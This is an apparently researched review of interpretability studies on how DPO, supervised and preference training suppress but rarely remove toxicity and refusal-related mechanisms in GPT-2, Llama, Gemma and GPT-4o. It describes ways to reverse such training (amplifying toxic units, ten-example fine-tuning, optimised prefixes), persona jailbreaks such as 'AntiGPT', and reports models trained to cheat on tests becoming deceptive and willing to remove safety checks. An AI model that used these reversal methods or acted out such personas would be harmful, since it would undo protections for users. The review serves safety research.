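The version that Lee and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML adds Llama 2 7B, a larger model from Meta. Its parameters also kept a cosine similarity above 0.99, but it avoids toxicity differently. A unit in Llama 2 multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that can block the other, and after DPO the gates turned the toxic units off. (Every unit has such a gate, so this isn't gating in the earlier sense.)

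### Amplifying the toxic units

If the toxic units are intact but inactive, researchers should be able to reactivate them. Lee and colleagues took the seven units whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their key vectors by 10 in the corrected GPT-2. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity did not get worse. This is strong evidence against removal, since the later layers evidently still turn these units' output into toxic text.

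The scaling experiment is weaker evidence for bypass. Lee and colleagues describe scaling as enlarging the region in which the units are active, but by their own formula it doesn't, because 10 k · x is positive exactly when k · x is. (GPT-2's units also have a constant term that the formula omits. If it is negative, larger keys do lower the threshold.) Scaling certainly makes a strongly active unit add far more of its value vector than it did in the original model. Seven greatly amplified units might therefore outweigh DPO's other changes, even if those changes were the main way DPO reduced toxicity. A closer test would restore the units to their activations before DPO and measure how much toxicity returns.

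Experiments on the uncorrected model partly support this objection. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the activations of toxic units in the original GPT-2 medium by 10, and toxicity rose rapidly with the number of units they amplified. When they suppressed the toxic units instead, the toxicity score fell by less than 0.08, and suppressing more of them sometimes made it rise again. So the toxic units can cause toxic text, but GPT-2 can also produce it without them. Since suppressing these units directly has so little effect, DPO probably doesn't owe most of its success to suppressing them indirectly.

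Duan and colleagues conclude that toxicity depends on the combined output of the MLP units along a few directions that many layers share. That would also explain why subtracting a single direction worked so well for Lee and colleagues.

### How much the toxic units explain

The offset could reduce toxicity in two ways. It could keep the residual stream from activating the toxic units, which is the bypass account. It could also lower the scores of toxic words directly, whether or not the toxic units activate, because the residual stream carries the offset to the output.

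Activation patching can test whether quieter toxic units fully explain the drop in toxicity. An experimenter records some activations in one model, then runs another model and overwrites the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, while the rest of the network computes as usual. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, applied this to GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They set the toxic units in each original model to the activations those units had after DPO and changed nothing else. If quieter toxic units were the whole explanation, the patched model should have been about as harmless as the corrected one.

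The toxic units accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. In GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.335, so the toxic units would account for a fall of at most about 0.08.

The estimate has varied with the method. An early workshop version of the research, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to the deactivation of toxic units. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later put the figure at 4.9% in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, based on how much the units' output along the probe's direction fell. The share also depends on how many units count as toxic, but they are not the main cause in any of the estimates.

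The bypass account has another problem. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 GPT-2 units best aligned with the probe had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO, so there was little activity to bypass on a typical token. This doesn't prove that the units were irrelevant, because a unit with a negative average could still be active on a few important tokens.

### Small shifts across the network

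Yang and colleagues looked for the rest of the effect in the other units. They estimated each unit's contribution as the change in its activation multiplied by the component of its value vector along the probe's direction:

contribution = (m_after − m_before) × (v · w)

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A negative result means that the unit now pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity, or more away from it. For instance, if v · w is −2 and the activation rises from −0.15 to −0.10, the contribution is 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1.

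In GPT-2, 58% of all units changed in this helpful direction and 42% in the harmful one. In the three larger models, only 52% or 53% of the changes were helpful. DPO's effect is the net result of these opposing changes, many of which cancel out.

The helpful units fall into four groups, according to whether each unit's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last two columns give each group's share of the helpful units in two of the models.

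| Value vector points | Activation before | Helpful change | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Only the top row resembles the original explanation, and even that row contains about 4,000 units in GPT-2, compared with the 128 that Lee and colleagues singled out.

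Yang and colleagues then patched the helpful changes into each original model. As a check, they did the same with the harmful ones.

| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | Helpful changes only | Harmful changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

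(The original GPT-2 scores higher here than in the 2024 study, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.)

The projections evidently reflect real effects on toxicity, because patches chosen by projection alone changed the toxicity of the generated text in the predicted direction. It is more doubtful that the four groups are four mechanisms. Any unit with a helpful change belongs to one of the groups by definition, and selecting only the helpful changes would produce a push away from toxicity even if the changes were random. Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random, and the correlation between a unit's shift and its alignment with the probe was at most 0.004 in any model.

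Despite that near-zero correlation, DPO changed some units more than others. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the changes regardless of sign. They found that DPO changed activations most in the units that point most strongly towards toxicity or most strongly away from it. This U-shaped pattern can leave a linear correlation close to zero. The toxic units probably do change more than most, but there are too few of them to account for the result.

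Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how little each unit has to change. Without using anything learned from DPO's activations, they adjusted 55% of the units in each group by just 1%, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. GPT-2's toxicity fell to 0.203, slightly lower than DPO had achieved. However, the analysis uses only one toxic direction per model. When they tried three in GPT-2, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so the units could no longer be sorted cleanly into the four groups.

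The value vectors kept a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in this study too, so the toxic units survive on both accounts. The accounts differ on where the correction might fail. On the bypass account, some input might reactivate the toxic units. Yang and colleagues think the harmful capabilities are "thinly masked" by small shifts throughout the network, so a disturbance in any part of it might expose them. They infer this from the size and spread of the shifts.

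### How easily the toxicity returns

Sepahvand and colleagues tested the durability of DPO more directly, on GPT-2 medium and on Gemma 2B, a newer Google model. In one attack, which comes close to testing the offset, they computed the average difference between the original and corrected models' activations on toxic text at every layer, then removed that direction from the corrected model's activations as it ran. They also fine-tuned the corrected models on ten toxic examples, and searched automatically for a prompt prefix that would make the corrected model's activations resemble the original's.

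| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| After DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Offset direction removed | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Fine-tuned on ten toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| With the optimised prefix | 0.660 | 0.269 |

Removing the offset direction restored 31% of the toxicity that GPT-2 had lost, but less than 2% of what Gemma had lost. This attack also deletes whatever lay along the direction before DPO, so it doesn't exactly reverse the offset. Still, a single offset per layer looks like a partial explanation for GPT-2 and a poor one for Gemma. Just ten examples restored 46% of the lost toxicity in GPT-2 and 25% in Gemma, which suggests suppression in both models, though Gemma, the newer model, was harder to revert by every method.

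The paper's alternative to DPO trains the model until a small classifier can no longer distinguish its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. This method held up better than DPO against most of the attacks. But when the offset direction was removed from GPT-2 trained this way, its toxicity rose from 0.206 to 0.308, about as much as with DPO, so even training aimed at the internal representation had not removed the model's ability to produce toxic text.

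Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested whether information about toxicity remains readable in Gemma-3-1B, a 2025 model, after DPO. DPO cut the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. New probes, trained on the corrected model's activations, still ranked a toxic reply above a harmless one 77% of the time. The original probes did so 87% of the time, which is odd because the new probes should do at least as well. The likely reason is noise, since the experiment was small and they ran it only once. The results suggest that DPO left toxicity partly readable, but can't show whether the model still uses that information.

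*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still repeats the bypass explanation, although its experiments fit the distributed account better. An existing unlearning method worked poorly on toxicity, so the researchers used an objective that covers several layers.

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond toxicity. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six preference-training methods in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, using general judgements of answer quality and three recent models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, DPO made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate. The researchers link this to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share. Two of the other methods largely preserved the original geometry, and a method's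 effects could differ between models.

Sinha and colleagues used LoRA to train only the attention steps, so every MLP weight stayed unchanged. After such a correction, the weight comparison that Lee and colleagues made would show every toxic value vector intact, however thoroughly the correction had worked. Any evidence about what had changed would have to come from the activations.

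## Safety training in small synthetic models and open chat models

The researchers who studied GPT-2 had to use a probe to infer which units promote toxic text, and their estimates of how much those units matter varied with the method. Such experiments are easier to interpret if the researchers already know what a model can do and how it does it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already built small models with known abilities and fine-tuned them on something else. They thought fine-tuning might delete the old ability, make the model rely on a different one, or keep the old ability and slightly modify its output. In most of their experiments, the old ability remained under a small modification, which they call a wrapper.

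### A wrapper around an intact ability

Jain and colleagues built some of the models with Tracr, a software library that converts a hand-written program into transformer weights. They trained others from scratch on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expands symbols at random into longer strings. These models learned to answer simple questions about a string, such as how often the letter "a" occurs.

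The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count b instead. In some training sets, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1. Counting a is the old ability, and adding 1 is the wrapper. For "abbab" this method gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct. For "aab" it also gives 3, which is wrong because the string has only one b.

For some models, only 0.1% of the counting questions in their original training were about b. After fine-tuning on strings with the extra b, these models did well only on test strings that also had it. Models whose original training included more questions about b often learned to count b properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

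To check whether the fine-tuned models could still count occurrences of a, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose deletion most improved performance on that old task. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and reduced performance on the new task. Deleting neurons can't build a counting mechanism, so the mechanism must have survived fine-tuning. This result held when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a hundredth of its average in the original training.

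A linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' residual streams about as accurately as from the original models'. Its accuracy dropped only at a higher learning rate, a tenth of the average rate in the original training, and only in models whose original training had rarely included questions about b. In the Tracr models, where the attention steps could be inspected directly, the original program attends only to a. After fine-tuning at the low learning rate, the model still attended to a, though its task was now to count b.

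The researchers also retrained the models to count a. Models whose training data had often included questions about b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others took about 3,000. A control model originally trained to count b took 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and did so only at the higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues ran an experiment closer to correcting a chatbot than letter counting is, using small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They first trained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then to stop writing twists, and finally to write them again. For comparison, they taught a model that had never seen twists to write them. The cheating experiment by He and colleagues had no such control.

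Most versions of the corrective training worked poorly, leaving twists in 31% to 69% of the stories. One version reduced this to 12%, the same rate as the control at the start, so it gives the fairest comparison. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist as training on twists proceeds.

| | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected at the higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
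| Corrected at the lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The corrected models relearned faster, but the samples were probably very small. Nearly all the published percentages are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The comparison after 30 steps would then be nine or seven stories for the corrected models against five for the controls. The training loss is better evidence, because the corrected models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

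A wrapper is a form of suppression in the sense used earlier. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists the wrapper result alongside newer studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities, and in which SFT and DPO improved models' use of the text they were given, largely by reusing what the models had already learned. Those studies show that training tends to build on existing mechanisms when it adds a skill. The TinyStories experiment is more relevant to the separate question of whether such mechanisms also survive training meant to suppress them.

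### A language with safe and unsafe tasks

In safety training, unlike in counting letters, the same skill may be harmless in one request and harmful in another. A model may explain how to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs, but it should refuse to explain how to design a bomb. For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language with this property.

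Each input in the language consists of two operators followed by 15 to 25 symbols of text. An operator replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table, and the model has to apply both operators and output the result. Safety training used ten operators and two kinds of text. Eight operators were safe with one kind of text and two were safe with the other, and the remaining operators in each case were unsafe. On unsafe inputs the model had to output only a null symbol, which stands for a refusal.

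Jain and colleagues trained small transformers, with six layers and about three million parameters, using three methods at two learning rates each. Supervised training used only examples of the right outputs. DPO and a version of unlearning also used examples of wrong outputs. The unlearning method directly lowers the probability of following an unsafe instruction.

All the trained models separated safe from unsafe inputs internally. To measure this, the researchers averaged the activations on safe inputs to get a vector μ_S and on unsafe inputs to get μ_U, and for each new activation a computed

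τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

An activation 5 units from the unsafe mean and 2 units from the safe mean has τ = 3, and a negative τ means the activation is closer to the unsafe mean. The two groups were furthest apart in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did, and the higher learning rate separated them more than the lower one. Distances also grow if all activations get larger, but a clustering algorithm without access to the labels found the same two groups in the later layers.

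To find out what separates the groups, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights afterwards. They focused on the change ΔW in the matrix W, which computes the inputs to the MLP units and whose rows are the key vectors described earlier. In a small example of the pattern they found, W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and ΔW has the rows (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The second number of each input measures how unsafe the request is.

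| | W alone | W + ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Safe input (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Unsafe input (3, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |

The original W can't produce an output with a nonzero third component. ΔW doesn't change the output for the safe input, but it adds a third component to the output for the unsafe input, which later layers can use to trigger a refusal.

The third axis in this example is the left null space of W, the set of directions perpendicular to every output that W can produce. Jain and colleagues mean this space when they describe safety training as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space. The unsafe input keeps its old components, 3 and 1, and gains another, so nothing has been erased at this point in the network. The phrase can be misread as referring to the ordinary null space, which contains the inputs that a matrix maps to zero. A model that mapped unsafe inputs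 to zero would have lost the information in them.

Some overlap between ΔW and the left null space is inevitable. In these models W turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random vector of length 1 would have a component of length about 0.87 in the left null space. ΔW overlapped more with this space after safety training than after further training on ordinary instructions, which is more informative than the overlap alone. ΔW also had a large effect on activations from unsafe inputs and almost none on those from safe inputs.

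To test this account causally, the researchers added varying amounts of ΔW to the original weights. Larger amounts mainly changed behaviour on unsafe inputs, as predicted. Supervised training was the weakest of the three methods, but adding more than its full ΔW made refusals more robust without harming performance on safe inputs.

Judged by behaviour alone, the three methods look the same. The first two columns of results below are all close to 100%.

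| Method | Learning rate | Safe instructions followed | Null output on unsafe inputs | Unsafe instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Lower | 99.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| Supervised | Higher | 99.9% | 99.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | Lower | 98.7% | 100.0% | 40.7% |
| DPO | Higher | 98.6% | 99.6% | 11.8% |
| Unlearning | Lower | 99.7% | 99.9% | 31.2% |
| Unlearning | Higher | 99.8% | 99.9% | 5.0% |

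It is unclear what the last column measures. A model that outputs the null symbol on every unsafe input can't also follow 72.8% of unsafe instructions, so the two columns must describe different measurements. If the last one shows how much of the ability remains available under some other condition, supervised training left most of it in place and unlearning at the higher learning rate left very little. That ranking matches the clustering, but it is weak evidence because it depends on this reading of the column.

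The design of the language also favours a switch over deletion. Six of the ten operators are safe with one kind of text and unsafe with the other, so a model that lost them would fail on safe inputs. Only two are unsafe with both kinds, and testing those two separately would show whether training deletes abilities the model doesn't need. Real safety training probably faces the same constraint, since much of what a model needs to give harmful answers also helps it give harmless ones.

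Jain and colleagues looked for the same patterns in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The chat versions separated safe from unsafe prompts, while the versions without chat training did not. In Llama 2 the weight changes also lay largely in the left null space. But Meta had not released a version with instruction training and no safety training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of chat training.

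### Parallel activations and changed latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* isolates safety training better by fine-tuning a separate copy of Google's instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, calling software tools, and refusing harmful requests. The tool-calling set had only 50 examples, and the others had 2,000 each. The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, both in the residual stream and in the 262,144 latents of a fixed SAE.

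| | Residual stream, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | SAE latents, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

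The two sets of figures are compatible. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because the large first number dominates. If the SAE subtracts that number as a constant, the remainder changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 could have this effect, so a high similarity between raw activations is little evidence about whether the smaller components changed.

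Comparing latents can also exaggerate a change. These SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so a latent just above its threshold can drop to zero after a tiny shift. A similarity of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that training rewrote 44% of what the layer represents. Random changes of the same size as the real ones would provide a baseline.

The study claims that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, disrupts mostly early layers. It reports 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for safety training, compared with 10 and 20 for mathematics, 10 and 10 for sentence inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling.

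These counts don't support the claim, because they are always ten times the number of outlier directions, however many latents were affected. The study took the main directions in which activations had shifted, nudged the original activations along each one, and measured how many latents switched on or off. It classed a direction as an outlier if nudging along it switched unusually many latents for its layer, then listed the ten most affected latents for each outlier. Safety training had three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives counts of 30 and 10.

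However, the study's own similarity scores show that safety training changed the latents at layer 22 (0.707) far more than those at layer 7 (0.898), as the other tasks did. In the artificial language, safe and unsafe inputs were also furthest apart in later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites SAE research that found the final layers most important for following instructions, although refusing them may depend on different layers.

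GPT-5.4-mini sorted the listed latents into categories using automatically written descriptions. It classified only two of the 30 latents that safety training disrupted at layer 7 as safety-related, and none of the ten at layer 22. The samples are small and the descriptions imperfect, but a model can apparently learn to refuse more requests even if the features that change most are not ones an observer would label as harmful. Researchers who track only features labeled as harmful could miss most of what training did.

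### Six preference-training methods

The comparison by Sinha and colleagues, cited earlier for its DPO results, covers six ways to correct a model other than supervised training. Besides DPO and GRPO, it includes proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm developers have traditionally used for RLHF. SimPO and ORPO train on pairs of answers, like DPO, but without a frozen copy of the original model. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad.

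The researchers applied each method to SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and trained linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each model's best layer.

| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
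| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate in every model. ORPO and DPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen but had little effect in SmolLM. Higher separability did not mean better answers. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, KTO left Llama's score almost unchanged (from 6.33 to 6.31), while DPO raised it slightly to 6.45.

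Not all of these differences are due to the methods. ORPO's learning rate was ten times as high as DPO's, and ORPO badly damaged Llama, whose MT-Bench score fell to 2.12. Llama's internal changes under ORPO may result from that damage. KTO had its own version of the training data, and the researchers drew the probe's examples from the version used for each method, so KTO's probe may have had an easier task. DPO and SimPO are easier to compare fairly because they used the same training pairs and learning rate. Both slightly improved Llama's answers, but DPO lowered the probe's accuracy on Llama by about four points and SimPO did not, so similar behaviour can evidently accompany different internal changes.

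Sinha and colleagues use SAEs and crosscoders to explain the changes. They argue that ORPO weakens shared features instead of rotating them as DPO does. Their evidence is the latent with the highest average activation in each original model. After ORPO, this latent was much less active in Llama and Qwen but about as active as before in SmolLM. GRPO reduced its activity in SmolLM at one of the two layers they examined.

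This part of the evidence is weak. Each SAE was trained on only 200,000 tokens. The paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 latents, yet it discusses latents with numbers such as 15,132 and 6,910. About 95% of the crosscoders' latents never became active.

The rule for classifying the remaining latents is also doubtful. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a latent counted as specific to the trained model if its direction in that model made up more than half the combined length of its two directions. A latent with a share of 0.51 would therefore count as specific to the trained model, even though its two directions are nearly equal in length. The explanations for the probe results partly depend on this rule, though the results themselves don't.

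Other research also finds differences between training methods, though not always the same ones. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found stronger activations after PPO and GRPO, but weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO. Sinha and colleagues' probes, however, showed a change after DPO but none after PPO. Both results may be right, because probe accuracy and activation strength are different quantities.

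### What "shallow" can mean

Many researchers describe fine-tuning as shallow. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the name Surface Alignment Hypothesis for one version of this idea, that supervised training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Its supporters point out that about 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model a useful assistant, and that training mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic words. This evidence suggests that a model has little to learn, but it doesn't establish how many layers change or whether the old behaviour could return.

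Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, tested depth more directly with activation patching. They replaced all of a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with its predecessor's activations on the same prompt. In most of the models, the text stayed fluent and the behaviour reverted towards the predecessor's, even when many fine-tuned layers followed the patched one. The later layers could still use the old activations.

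The depth at which this happened varied widely. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, returned after a swap 19% to 25% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and one version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen and OLMo models, it returned only when the swap came 46% to 60% of the way through. Across 29 combinations of model and behaviour, the layers whose weights had changed most did not predict the depth at which the behaviour reverted, so weight changes are a poor guide to where a correction takes effect.

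If swapping in the predecessor's activations reverses the effect of fine-tuning, that doesn't prove the fine-tuned model still contains what it needs to produce the unwanted behaviour by itself, because the swapped activations may supply the behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi raise this problem for models trained to forget dangerous knowledge. They also note that a reversal at some layer could mean either that the earlier layers contain the whole change or that the later layers contain part of it but can't overcome the old activations.

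Whether fine-tuning is shallow therefore depends on the measure and the training method. Refusal training appears to change Gemma's raw activations only slightly but its latents considerably. A wrapper that can be undone by deleting a few neurons is shallow in a stronger sense, but Jain and colleagues found such wrappers most clearly at low learning rates and when the training data rewarded a shortcut. A large internal change also does not imply that training removed a feature, since the feature may only have rotated.

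A more basic limitation is that, apart from the TinyStories models, none of the models began with a fault that the researchers had planted or located, so there was no known source of misbehaviour to measure before and after correction. Gemma 3 1B had already received Google's instruction training, so it probably refused many harmful requests before the extra training began. Sinha and colleagues used general preference data, which target no particular fault, and they warn that larger models may behave differently.

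## Persona features in GPT-4o made misaligned by insecure code

Unlike most of those models, models with emergent misalignment have a fault that researchers introduced deliberately. The researchers know which training data caused it and still have the model from before that training. Wang and colleagues, whose study appeared in June 2025 and later at the machine learning conference ICLR, used this to search GPT-4o for what makes training on insecure code, or on bad advice about cars, lead to general malice. They found ten latents, the strongest of which seems to represent a toxic character.

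### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which had learned only to predict ordinary text. It was a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token, and it was trained on 136 billion tokens. They chose the base model because they expected the relevant concepts to form before chat training, though an SAE trained on it could miss features that chat training creates.

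The researchers measured misalignment with 44 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off topic, absurd or a refusal, they sampled another. The misalignment score therefore covers only usable answers, so they set a separate limit on incoherence.

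They compared each latent's average activation on these prompts before and after fine-tuning, leaving out the system message. A latent's number, such as #10, is its rank by average increase in activation across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at a strength of 0.4, which means adding a vector 40% as long as a typical activation at that layer. This is a substantial change, since it turns the activation by about 22 degrees if the vector is perpendicular to it. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The table below lists the ten strongest latents. Its last column gives the rank each would have had if the researchers had measured the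 increase on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts.

| Latent | What its most activating texts have in common | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | Sarcastic "what not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
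| #249 | Understatement | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The 44 prompts were already known to expose the misbehaviour, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would have no such list. The first four latents would still have ranked in the top 100 without the list. Steering is harder when the fault is unknown, because someone has to decide which behaviour to grade.

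### The toxic persona latent

In ordinary web text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples in OpenAI's summary include a German fighter pilot laughing about firing on a crowd in an English market square and a fan-fiction character plotting to trap Harry Potter into marriage. The output words that best match the latent's direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

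In chat conversations the latent responds strongly to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules, while others disguise the request, for example as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and had another model pick out the persona jailbreaks, which describe a transgressive character in detail. The latent's peak activation was higher for a persona jailbreak than for an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and higher than for a different kind of jailbreak 93% of the time.

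That second figure is the best reason to call the latent a persona and not just a detector of harmful requests, since both groups of prompts try to obtain forbidden answers. It isn't conclusive, because persona jailbreaks may also contain cruder language, and the latent could be responding to that.

Some support comes from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for insecure code or bad advice. The reasoning of the resulting models sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona", or characters from well-known jailbreaks such as "AntiGPT". Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned such characters much less often.

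### Steering towards and away from it

Adding latent #10's direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain. When a user offered to grant the steered model one wish, the response was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. OpenAI notes that answers at the steering strengths used were sometimes incoherent or broke off.

Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. It suppressed nearly all the misalignment in the insecure-code model but left a good deal in the model trained on bad legal advice, so something else must contribute to the legal model's misalignment.

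Other latents probably contribute to the misbehaviour too. On a broader set of 179 prompts, steering with latent #10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm latent, #31, did cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents #31 and #55, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent, #249. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which is consistent with latent #55 having the strongest effect on absurdity. But no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single latent.

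These experiments show that the direction can cause misalignment and that taking it away can reduce misalignment. They provide less evidence about how much of the misalignment caused by fine-tuning came through this latent, because the researchers chose steering strengths for their effects on behaviour and did not match them to the increase in the latent's activation after fine-tuning. Activation patching, as in the GPT-2 experiments, would measure the latent's contribution more directly.

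### What its activity predicts

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic advice and code. The change in latent #10's average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and a single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart.

The result partly follows from how the latents were ranked, because this one ranked high due to its increase in nine of the misaligned models. But the ranking did not use the models trained on correct data, and the latent did not rise as much in those, so the rise was not a general effect of fine-tuning on advice or code.

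Latent #10 also became more active before broad misalignment appeared. The researchers trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Broad misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were bad for insecure code, and once 25% were bad for subtly wrong health advice. The latent was already substantially more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

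This early rise helps to rule out the possibility that the latent was merely reacting to malicious text the model had just written. The averages could include the assistant's answers as well as the prompts, so such text could have raised them, but a model that scores 0% has written little or none. However, the score covers only broad malice. The rate of insecure code rose before the other measures did, so the latent's rise did not necessarily precede every change in behaviour.

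GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The model trained to cheat was also more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks in test scenarios. But in some models trained on human-written data, the latent was barely active even though they gave both incoherent and misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, since it mostly vanished when they excluded incoherent models. Whether or not they are right, low activation of latent #10 doesn't show that a model behaves well.

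### Why bad data strengthens the persona

Giving wrong answers about car maintenance doesn't require a villain persona, so Wang and colleagues investigated why training on such answers would strengthen one. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, without changing its weights, and measured the loss on each dataset. Loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the dataset's answers. Steering lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice.

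A little calculus shows why this matters. If h is the activation, d the latent's direction and α a small amount of steering, then

L(h + αd) ≈ L(h) + α (g · d)

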